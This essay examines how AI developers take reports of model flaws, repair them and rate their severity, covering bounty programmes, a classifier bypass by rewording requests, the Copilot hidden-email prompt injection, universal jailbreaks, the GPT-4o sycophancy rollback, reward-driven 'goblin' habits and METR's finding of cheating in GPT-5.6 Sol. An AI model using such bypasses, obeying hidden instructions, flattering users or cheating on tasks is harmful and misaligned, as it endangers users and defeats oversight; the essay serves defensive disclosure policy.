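| Google | Accepted | Excluded | Feedback button |
| Meta | Accepted | Excluded | Excluded |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Accepted | By email | By email |

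OpenAI's largest rewards are for security bugs, with up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026). In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a second public programme for safety problems that aren't security vulnerabilities. It covers agents that do harmful things, including when hidden text hijacks a user's agent. It excludes jailbreaks, and its examples of unwanted results include rude language and information that anyone could find with a search engine. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its private biology programme permanent and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

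Two conditions in the safety programme would exclude some serious flaws. A hijack must work at least 50% of the time. This gives reporters a clear target and saves the company from investigating flukes, but it would exclude a web page that hijacked about 400 of every 1,000 visiting agents. The programme also considers flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A missing permission check easily meets the remediation condition, but a tendency to give bad medical advice may not if the only remedy is more training. OpenAI (2025) is stricter about CVE identifiers, excluding jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses altogether.

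Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covered technical vulnerabilities and excluded the content of a model's answers, and the company's current bug bounty does the same. It gives an email address for jailbreaks and similar concerns. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Those questions define precisely what the safeguards should prevent, but only accepted participants may see them, and the company grades the answers at its "sole criteria and discretion". Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has a form that anyone can use to report a universal jailbreak of this kind.

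The best recent account of the other companies' policies comes from two critics, Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety non-profit MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content from their vulnerability programmes. Google argues that such problems take a long time to fix, and it relies on feedback inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the thumbs-down button, they got no acknowledgement and found no place to describe a method of attack rather than one bad answer. SpaceXAI refers people to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received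 only an automated reply.

As of 2024, according to Cattell and colleagues, Microsoft's AI bounty judged prompt injection by its consequences, excluding it unless the attack reached privileged information belonging to other users. This rule avoids most arguments about what the model was supposed to do, because nearly everyone agrees that one customer shouldn't be able to read another's data, but it also leaves out the cases people disagree about.

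### British advice on safeguard bypasses

On 2 September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute published *From bugs to bypasses*, which gives advice on programmes that take reports of safeguard bypasses. The advice draws on the NCSC's guidance for ordinary vulnerability disclosure and on the institute's experience of judging one of Gray Swan's attack competitions. Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, reports that it covers both bounty and disclosure programmes, and that the two organisations want developers to have mature security management before starting one. Otherwise the developer may mishandle the reports it has asked for.

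Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main principles. A programme needs a clearly defined scope, so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should do its own review and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them. The OLMo trial is a good argument for reviewing internally first, because such a review could have caught the permissive WildGuard set-up before 495 people began to attack it.

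The two agencies also warn that sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They leave several questions to further research, including what incentives to offer, how public a programme should be, and how to judge a weakness when nobody knows where the model will be deployed. They sensibly call for a clear scope, but a clear scope can still be very narrow.

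### A disputed bypass

In June 2026, one of the leading AI models went offline because of a disagreement about what a safeguard was for. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests about cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a way past them and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. On 12 June, after learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

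Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, described the method to The Atlantic (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" when given deliberately insecure code, but complied when someone asked it to "fix this code" and then took some further manual steps. Moussouris called this "the model working as intended". Anthropic had sent her the report but wasn't paying her.

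Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers are designed to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful one is less likely to get through. The company calls this a safety margin and says the Amazon method only got past the classifiers within this margin. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

The two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the classifiers had failed. They had not failed if their purpose is to stop the model from giving attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. But if they exist to block the requests they are set to block, a user who gets an answer by rewording the request has found a flaw. The report seems to have been good evidence that people could evade the filter, but it did little to show that anyone was in danger. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that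 blocks the method more than 99% of the time, though it also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests.

Soon afterwards, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should and shouldn't block. They should always block ransomware, for example, and for now also exploit development, even though security professionals do this legitimately. They may block some searches for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, and they should allow people to fix known ones. Getting the model to reveal its hidden instructions doesn't count as a breach, since the company publishes them. The list is much like the statement of scope proposed in CFD, and publishing it earlier would have shortened the June dispute.

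One of the boundaries will move even if the list stays the same. The classifiers should block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, so a given search may become acceptable when a competitor releases a better model. Vendors also move their boundaries on purpose. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's blocks on biology by about 85% in August, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Some questions that would have needed a jailbreak in July could have been asked directly a few weeks later. A report should therefore give the date of the card or policy it relies on, and vendors should keep the old versions available.

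### Who should decide

Vendors have good reasons for wanting to set their own scope. They know what a product is for, and a single rule for base models and children's tutors would suit neither. They also have to read the reports. The OLMo panel spent two days on two hundred of them, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could receive far more. A safety margin is a compromise between stopping attackers and annoying everyone else, and outsiders who never hear from the annoyed customers may keep asking for more blocking. Letting vendors set the scope would also match practice in software, where companies decide what their bounties cover.

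A vendor that judges reports about its own product gains by rejecting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand testing, so admitting a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. It may also be risky, since a record of the problem could help someone who later sues for negligence. Developers mostly grade jailbreaks by unpublished rubrics, and one developer might hardly care about a finding that another considers extremely serious. Both writers look for jailbreaks themselves and have had reports disputed or ignored, so they have a stake in the matter as well as experience of it.

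They want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for an outside specialist to apply. Developers that grade reports themselves would ideally let reporters appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and it would have to include the decision in published statistics. Later, a separate organisation would take reports year-round and grade them by a common standard, and participating companies would pay the bounties. This partly answers the funding question that CFD leaves open, though the organisation would need some protection against companies that threatened to stop paying.

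The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate choosing a model's purpose from judging whether the model has failed at it. The vendor is usually the right party to choose what its product is for, within limits that it cannot waive in a model card, such as the law on sexual images of children. But it is badly placed to be the only judge of whether the product has failed, especially when no one else has the data.

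How much an outside panel can add also depends on the subject. Specialists in biology could probably agree on whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, so a panel could settle most disputes about that. A panel on content moderation would first have to choose between two meanings of neutrality, and it has no more right to make that choice than the social network does. Perhaps the most anyone can reasonably ask of the network is to publish the meaning it has chosen and let someone else check its figures.

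## Repairing a model and checking the repair

A vendor who accepts that a behaviour is a flaw still has to work out what to change. Adding a missing check fixed the flaw in OpenSSL, but a language model has no such check to add. The parameters that produce its bad advice about medicines also produce its good advice. The vendor can rarely tell which parameters are responsible, and a change large enough to remove the bad advice may also alter answers that nobody complained about.

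Most repairs to models are therefore mitigations rather than fixes in Spring and colleagues' strict sense. These repairs vary considerably in how long they take and how much worse they make the model for ordinary users.

### Changed instructions and added filters

Rewriting the system prompt is the quickest remedy, since it takes hours and needs no training. OpenAI did this in 2026 after its models started putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, which was mostly harmless. Staff noticed the tendency when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's programming tool, and added an instruction against it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) includes a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who prefer the original behavior. The model still has the tendency, so it can reappear wherever the instruction is absent. An instruction can also have side effects.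 For example, a line in Claude Code's system prompt lowered an evaluation score by 3%.

Adding a filter, usually a classifier that reads requests, answers or both, takes longer, perhaps days or weeks, and leaves the model unchanged. The vendor needs examples to train the filter and has to run it on every request. The filter also blocks some harmless requests, as the classifier added to Claude Fable 5 did.

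Filters miss things too. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI uses fast classifiers to pick out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model to judge them. Together they caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity examples in a deliberately hard test set. OpenAI worries less about any single miss because it expects a serious attacker to need help with many steps. If an attacker needed five answers, each with an independent 19.4% chance of getting through, all five would get through about three times in 10,000. But a disguise that has worked once will probably work again, so the real chance could be far higher. This is a good reason for OpenAI's focus on universal jailbreaks.

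### The return to an older GPT-4o

A vendor can also go back to an earlier version of the model. The best-documented case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published by OpenAI, says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

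OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff watching early use could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Users therefore had the flawed model for about five days at most.

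The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that steers training towards some answers and away from others. OpenAI initially believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Removing the thumbs ratings alone might not have fixed the problem, so it made sense to undo the whole update.

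OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update. A vendor without such a test will also struggle to tell whether a repair has worked. OpenAI promised to add a sycophancy test and to let problems of this kind block a release.

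A rollback fixes only the flaws that the update introduced, not those that every earlier version shares. It also brings back any flaws that the update had fixed and removes the update's improvements, which in this case were meant to include fresher data and better use of memory.

### More training, or training from scratch

Further training changes the model itself. The developer adds examples of the right behaviour or adjusts the rewards, then continues training from the existing parameters. This commonly takes weeks or months, including testing. Every copy of the new model then has the new behaviour, but the model may also become more cautious about anything similar to the reported problem.

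OpenAI's published figures on biology requests show both sides of this. The rates below come from its own test sets and would differ in everyday use.

| Model | Unsafe answers to the most dangerous requests | Harmless requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, unsafe answers fell by more than half and wrong refusals doubled. GPT-5.5 kept nearly all of the safety gain with far fewer wrong refusals, so a given gain in safety doesn't always bring the same increase in wrong refusals. These models differ in many other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any single change to the training.

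Repairing a model can also make it less accurate. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes a competition to protect image classifiers against subtle noise that makes them mislabel pictures. The winning entry needed additional training on over a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. Attackers could still fool the protected systems more than half the time.

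Full retraining starts again from random parameters, normally with corrected data. It is the most thorough way to remove what a model learned from bad examples, but also the slowest and most expensive. Lohn and Hoffman report that OpenAI found a bug affecting GPT-3 but chose not to correct the data and retrain the model, because it decided the bug wasn't serious enough to justify the estimated cost of $4.6 million. Retraining can also produce new flaws.

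### Fewer permitted uses, or none

A vendor can leave the model unchanged and restrict what people may use it for. Amending the model card, as the Allen Institute did to address legal advice, can take a day, but it protects only people who read the card. A vendor that hosts its model can enforce the restriction. For example, GPT-5.6's safeguards block some laboratory help for ordinary users, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus, and OpenAI lets vetted life-science organisations apply for wider access. Legitimate researchers outside the programme lose that help too, and an attacker who gets hold of a vetted account can bypass the restriction.

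Withdrawing a hosted model takes effect immediately for everyone, including people who used it without trouble. Claude Fable 5, for example, was unavailable for 19 days. Withdrawal is much less disruptive before release. After several incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use and rebuilt the safeguards.

### Checking a repair on new cases

Suppose a reporter sends a vendor 100 prompts about medicines, and the model answers 80 of them with dangerous advice. The vendor trains the model further on those prompts and then runs three tests. The figures in this example are invented.

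| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers to the 100 reported prompts | 80% | 2% |
| Dangerous answers to 100 new prompts of the same kind | 80% | 35% |
| Harmless questions about medicines that the model refuses | 3% | 12% |

The flaw still occurs at nearly half its old rate when users write their own prompts, so a vendor who ran only the first test would wrongly announce that it had almost gone. Chance in the choice of new prompts can't explain the difference, since the 95% interval for 35 failures out of 100 is 26% to 45%. Training reduces errors on the examples it uses, and the model may have learned to recognise something incidental that those examples share, such as the reporter's way of phrasing a question.

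The OpenSSL repair didn't have this problem. It dealt with the cause, so it also covered the second type of message, which Lübbe reported only after the release.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, compared how well filters block familiar and new attacks. They tested six known jailbreaking methods on three language models, each with a filter on its input. For each method, they gave the defender one successful example, had another language model write imitations of it in up to 1,000 attempts, and trained the filter on these and on harmless requests. Successful attacks then fell by 99.6% on average when attackers used the same methods for new requests, and by 93.6% when they used altered versions of the methods. The share of successful attacks that remained was therefore about sixteen times larger for the altered versions.

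A cruder defence, which had a language model write text patterns for the filter to block, did worse on this comparison. Also given one example of each method, it cut successes more than fifteenfold on the original methods but lost much more of its effect on the altered versions.

A vendor should therefore set aside whole variants of the problem before starting the repair. If it held back only a random tenth of a hundred near-copies, the repaired model would pass those almost as easily as the ones used in the repair. If the repair fails on the held-back cases and the vendor adjusts it until it passes, the vendor needs new cases, because the old ones have now shaped the repair.

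A reporter with fifty examples could send the vendor forty and keep ten to try after the repair. If the true failure rate were still 35%, the model would handle ten independent examples correctly only about one time in 75. The vendor would have to give the reporter access to the repaired model, which seems a small concession for a check that the vendor can't influence. The reporter would also need to hold back some harmless requests, or the vendor could pass the check by making the model refuse every question about medicines.

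### Flaws that return after an update

A later update can undo a repair that passed these tests, or introduce a new flaw. Either is called a regression. An update meant to improve GPT-4o in other respects made it more sycophantic, and the goblin mentions returned after OpenAI had found their cause.

OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. The word "goblin" had become 175% more common in its answers, but this didn't seem alarming. After a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, staff traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's answers. A reward signal meant to encourage the personality had tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

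The habit also spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because developers reuse a model's own answers as examples in later training. In March 2026 the company retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used these words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the personality. A dangerous habit could survive the same way if the next model is already in training when a report arrives.

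A filter may not work on a new model either. Some of GPT-5.6's classifiers read the model's internal activity rather than its text, and OpenAI has to train and tune them separately for each model.

Improving a model can introduce new flaws. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, detected an unusually high rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI believes this may result from better instruction following and from training the model to be more persistent. However, the AI Security Institute found slightly less attempted cheating than with GPT-5.5 in its cybersecurity tests, so whether cheating got worse may depend on the task.

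Testing every new version with the stored samples from earlier reports will catch some of this. The vendor should add new variants each time, because it may since have trained the model on the stored prompts. Tests based on real failures seem worth the effort. OpenAI found that when it improved a model's results on tests built from past incidents, the model also behaved more safely in actual use.

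### Long-term work or a few examples

Google and some of its critics disagree about how quickly vendors can repair such problems. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) defend Google's reliance on feedback buttons in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. They explain that the buttons record the user's context and the model version, which staff need to diagnose problems and to carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company's view that a reward programme isn't "the right format" for such reports.

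Barton-Cooper and Gleave deny that the repairs need long-term work, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues are good evidence for this. A filter trained only on the examples let 12% of the original and altered attacks combined succeed, and adding the full number of imitations to the training reduced this to about 1.3%. Wrong refusals of real users' requests rose only slightly, but the filter had trained on requests from the same collection, which probably made the increase smaller than it would be on other requests.

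The experiments also have limits that favour Google. They covered six methods that were already public, and assumed that the vendor could recognise a successful attack afterwards. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the defence may design attacks around it, and that a quick response may be inadequate if a single answer can cause serious harm. Some attacks have needed more than a new filter. CyberScoop reports that one universal jailbreak, found in work with government testers, was so severe that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of trying to patch it.

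The two sides are partly talking about different remedies. Google means changing the model, while its critics mean blocking an attack before it reaches the model. On the evidence so far, the critics seem to have the better case on jailbreaks, since a filter can block attacks while the slower training continues.

Google's description fits better when a flaw involves no attacker. A request that leads a chatbot to invent a court case looks like any other legal question, so an input filter cannot recognise it.

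However, slow repair is a weak reason to turn away detailed reports. The filter method needs an example of how the attack works, which a thumbs-down on one bad answer may not provide.

### Models that people have downloaded

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone because the model ran on the company's servers. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but can't recall the copies they have already downloaded. Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said of the GPT-4o case, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back".

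Like the developer of an open-weight model, the OpenSSL project can't recall old copies of its software. How much this matters depends on whom the flaw endangers. If an open-weight spam filter wrongly blocks mail written in Welsh, the people running it want the repair and will install it much as they would a software patch. If the flaw lets users get help with a weapon, the people who most want that help can keep the old version. An attacker gains nothing by running an unpatched copy of OpenSSL on their own computer, but may gain a lot by running an unrepaired model there. They can also switch off any filter that came with the model, or train the model to stop refusing.

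Open weights have some advantages for repair. A company that uses the model can train it further or add a filter without waiting for the developer. Outsiders can run the old and new versions side by side to check whether the repair works on fresh cases. Work to prevent misuse, though, has to happen before release to be useful.

### What CSET expected in 2022

Lohn and Hoffman published their report eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and many of their examples concern image recognition. They argued that disclosure would have to adapt because flaws in models differ from software vulnerabilities in four ways. Later events have supported some of these claims more than others.

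They expected patches to be harder to make, often partial, and expensive or harmful to performance. This has largely held up, since the filters missed some cases and some biology questions were wrongly refused. They also expected repairs to be slow, but vendors of hosted models have found quick partial ones. OpenAI, for example, changed GPT-4o's instructions the same day it recognised the problem.

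Their best-supported claim is that many systems would be inherently vulnerable, meaning that vendors would know of weaknesses but be unable or unwilling to remove them. One reason is that protecting against one attack can increase exposure to another. For example, a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image may make it easier to fake one. OpenAI now accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and tries to make them hard to find.

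They also thought that a flaw might affect only one user's copy of a model, as when a phone's face recognition adapts to its owner. That description fits fine-tuned models and assistants with stored memories, but is a poor fit for jailbreaks of hosted assistants, because millions of people use the same parameters. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques.

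Lohn and Hoffman's claim that working attacks on models are brittle and of little practical use has held up worst. They were thinking of cases like a pattern painted on a missile launcher, which fails if one camera frame from the wrong angle reveals the launcher, but a jailbreak is text that anyone can copy. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that when the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. CybersecAsia says this took them only hours. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the use of jailbreaks by Russian cybercriminals and reports that Boko Haram trains its members in them. An attacker needs only one method that works, although most attempts still fail, as Gray Swan's competition showed.

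This undermines Lohn and Hoffman's recommendation that disclosures include working attacks more often. They wanted users to be able to test their own systems, and considered sharing attacks less risky than with software because the attacks were unreliable. Users still need to test their systems, but that argument about risk doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak. Lohn and Hoffman also predicted that responsibility would move from vendors to users. That has happened with downloaded and fine-tuned models, but a user of a hosted assistant can't roll it back or retrain it.

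### Spectre and other defects without a patch

Software and hardware have also had defects of this kind. Lohn and Hoffman point to Spectre and Meltdown, two processor vulnerabilities that became public in January 2018. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts on them early. With Spectre, an attacker can provoke wrong guesses and work out secrets from the traces those guesses leave in the processor's fast memory.

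Nobody could redesign the chips already in people's computers, and guessing ahead is a large part of what makes those chips fast. Vendors instead changed operating systems, browsers and other software to make the leak harder to exploit. These changes took a long time to arrive and reduced computers' performance. Researchers kept finding related attacks for years, much as they keep finding new jailbreaks. Old software can also be impossible to fix for more ordinary reasons. In 2017 the WannaCry attack hit Britain's National Health Service hard, partly because the health service still relied on Windows XP systems for which no patch was available.

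So security teams have dealt with partial repairs that have lasting drawbacks before, but with Spectre they understood the mechanism. Engineers could identify which processors used speculative execution in the dangerous way, find the code patterns that exposed secrets, insert barriers there, and design later chips differently. A developer who trains a model to refuse a class of requests has no comparable explanation of why it used to comply, and has to run new tests to estimate how often it still will.

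## Identifying a flaw and rating its severity

Spectre received CVE identifiers even though engineers couldn't remove it from chips already in use. The identifiers let a browser maker, a cloud company and a hospital's IT department know they were dealing with the same problem, and a severity score gave them some idea of how urgent it was. People who deal with flaws in trained models could use the same help. But an identifier has to refer to a particular thing and a severity score has to be based on particular consequences, and neither is easy to specify for a model.

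### A vulnerability in a training method

In a 2020 thought experiment, Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. Their main example is a real notice, VU#425163, which three of them had helped to write. CERT/CC published it on 19 March 2020 under its own numbering system. The notice concerns neural network classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters in small steps to reduce the loss.

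Suppose such a network, with trained parameters $\hat\theta$, gives an input $x$ the correct label $y$. The vulnerability is that an attacker can find another input $x'$ for which

$$\|x'-x\|<\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x';\hat\theta)=y'\neq y.$$

The first condition requires the new input $x'$ to be within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the old one, so a person might not see or hear a difference. The second requires the model to give it a wrong label, which the attacker can choose. Finding $x'$ takes seconds to weeks on ordinary computers. CERT/CC's examples are an audio clip that speech recognition transcribes as whatever the attacker wants, and stickers on a closed road course that made a Tesla change lanes.

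CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended training models on manipulated examples, which makes attacks harder but not impossible, and adding other defences around the model. It notified no vendors because its notice doesn't describe any particular product.

The lack of a vendor is the first obstacle to a CVE identifier. Under the 2020 rules, a problem had to count as a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one, but gradient descent has no owner. Spring and colleagues conclude that the researchers who first described the method would be a poor choice to maintain it in place of a vendor.

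The closest precedent is MD5, a hash function. It turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and software relied on nobody being able to create two files with the same fingerprint. Researchers learned to do that, and the weakness has an identifier, CVE-2004-2761, even though it lies in a mathematical procedure rather than in one company's program. But the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, had published MD5's specification and could be treated as its owner. Programmers could also switch to a stronger hash function, whereas Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model by gradient descent. Advising people to stop using gradient descent would have meant telling them to give up most of modern machine learning.

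The next obstacle is deciding how many identifiers to assign. Faults that can be fixed separately get separate identifiers, and the 2020 rules extended this principle to protocols and algorithms. If programmers can implement a specification securely, each product that implements it insecurely gets its own identifier; otherwise, all the products share one.

Floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers handle fractions, belongs to the first group. Its rounding errors have led to vulnerabilities, but programmers know how to avoid them. Gradient descent seems to belong to the second group. VU#425163 would therefore get a single identifier, which would apply to every spam filter, face recogniser and self-driving car that used gradient descent.

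A CVE entry for gradient descent would be of little use to an administrator, because security scanners look up a program's version and vendors seldom reveal which learning algorithm a product contains. The entry could also cause trouble, because many organisations have to fix anything with a CVE identifier promptly. When US rules require federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only problems with CVE identifiers. Agencies would therefore be required to patch gradient descent, even though no patch exists.

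A literal reading of the rules favoured giving VU#425163 an identifier anyway, but several of the paper's four writers and of the analysts at CERT/CC thought it belonged in CWE, the catalogue of general kinds of weakness. They were worried that it had no owner and no fix, and pointed out that many models never receive input from an attacker. CWE already had an entry, CWE-1039, for recognition systems that handle manipulated inputs badly. That entry matched one of the eleven kinds of deliberately caused machine learning failure listed by Microsoft and Harvard researchers, which suggested that CWE needed at least ten more entries.

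The case for CWE seems stronger, though Spring and colleagues don't settle the matter. A CWE entry can warn an engineer against relying on a classifier where attackers control the input, without implying that some version of the classifier is safe.

### How the score reaches 10.0

Spring and colleagues then scored VU#425163 with CVSS version 3.1. CVSS scoring assumes a reasonable worst case, so they imagined the flaw in software that steers a car and chose a value for each of the eight base metrics.

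| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | An attacker can send the input from far away |
| Attack complexity | Low | Software can automate the attack |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker needs no account |
| User interaction | None | Nobody else has to do anything |
| Scope | Changed | Fooling the model also changes what the car does |
| Confidentiality | None | They leave this kind of harm out |
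| Integrity | High | The model gives a wrong classification |
| Availability | High | The car could crash |

CVSS assigns each value a number. The first four metrics give the exploitability:

$$8.22\times0.85\times0.77\times0.85\times0.85\approx3.89.$$

The last three give a combined loss $I$, where "None" counts as 0 and "High" as 0.56:

$$I=1-(1-0)(1-0.56)(1-0.56)\approx0.806.$$

When the scope has changed, the impact is

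$$7.52\,(I-0.029)-3.25\,(I-0.02)^{15}\approx5.76.$$

The score is 1.08 times the sum of exploitability and impact. That comes to about 10.4, which the formula caps at 10.0.

This rating depends almost entirely on the classifier being used in a car. If the same kind of classifier sorted holiday photographs on a website, a successful attack would put a picture in the wrong album. The score would then be 5.3, with unchanged scope, a low loss of integrity and no loss of availability. Scoring a "reasonable worst case" works tolerably well for a mail server, because most mail servers do much the same job. A learning algorithm has no fixed use, so its score depends mostly on what use the scorer imagines. CERT/CC left the CVSS fields in its own notice blank, and the web page displays them as a score of 0.

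If nearly every classifier gets a score of 10.0, people can't use the score to decide what to do first. The metrics also don't record how often an attack succeeds. Attack complexity can only be low or high, so an attack that works every time could well get the same value as one that works once in fifty automated tries.

Spring and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in CVSS itself, since people who work on medical devices, robots and industrial control systems also complain that it doesn't suit their fields. They think a method in which each organisation sets priorities according to its own role and circumstances would be easier to adapt to machine learning.

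### Identifiers for trained models

The second thought experiment assigns the identifier to a trained model instead of to the method that produced it. This is more promising, because a model file has a version and can stay in use for years. The example is a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from two well-known systems for detecting people in video, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. Spring and colleagues call the imaginary entry "CVE-tee".

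An entry like this could give practical advice to, for example, a company that uses one of the detectors to watch a gate. The company could require staff to wear a uniform, or switch to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt. The notice about gradient descent could offer only general suggestions.

It is hard to decide which models the entry covers. The researchers who made the T-shirt didn't specify the exact model files they attacked. Others had rebuilt Faster R-CNN in several programming frameworks, and many more had trained their own versions on the same public image dataset. Some of these models might be similar enough to share an identifier, but someone would have to find and test them all.

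Every model would also need an entry. In 2020, all trained models were vulnerable to an attacker who knew how they were defended, and most entries would have had a critical score and no fix. Spring and colleagues see some value in warning anyone who planned to use a model for something sensitive, but they also worry that researchers would stop sharing models if publishing one hurt their reputation.

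One estimate was that flaws in machine learning models would need several hundred identifiers a year at most, compared with the about 20,000 that the CVE Program assigned in total in 2019. That estimate looks low now that anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and publish the result. The extra entries would also go into a database whose staff already no longer try to score every submission.

### Identifiers for products built on models

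In practice, the CVE Program has catalogued flaws in products that contain models, which avoids most of these problems. Spring and colleagues mention an early case, CVE-2019-8760, in the face recognition that unlocks Apple's phones. Apple said it had fixed the problem by improving the machine learning models but gave no details. The product still had an owner, a list of versions and an obvious security policy that other people's faces shouldn't unlock the phone.

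CVE-2019-20634 concerns an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. The filter wrote its scores into message headers. Two researchers collected enough of these scores to train a copy of the model, then used the copy to work out which wording the real filter would let through. Skylight's bypass of the Cylance malware detector was similar but never received an identifier. One difference is that Proofpoint's filter leaked its scores, which a vendor can fix by no longer writing them into headers.

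A more recent example is CVE-2025-32711, which Microsoft published in June 2025 for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. The firm Aim Security had found that instructions hidden in an incoming email could make Copilot pass internal data to an outsider, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft scored the vulnerability 9.3 and fixed it on its own servers. Customers had no patch to install, so the identifier served them only as a record of what had happened.

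The Copilot flaw's score of 9.3 is more informative than the 10.0 for gradient descent. Copilot's function and the data it can reach are known, so estimating the worst case doesn't require much guesswork. The score doesn't account for how often the attack worked.

The CVE Program's current rules could cover jailbreaks too, since a model can count as a product and a developer's policy may well forbid what a jailbreak obtains. But large vendors assign the identifiers for their own products, so much depends on how they interpret the rules, and OpenAI excludes jailbreaks. As a result, the catalogue has a growing number of entries for assistants that leaked people's data, while a method for getting dangerous help from a model may have no public identifier.

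### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Jailbreaks have also lacked a common measure of severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers dispute the severity of what outsiders report and decide alone how soon to update their safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for jailbreaks that affect cybersecurity. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models for defensive work.

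The CJS scale rates the severity of a jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score the jailbreak on four measures and add up the scores to get its level.

Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up an expert, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if the model mixes good answers with bad ones, because the attacker then needs expertise to tell them apart. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

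Breadth is the number of targets and kinds of attack a method works for. A method that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

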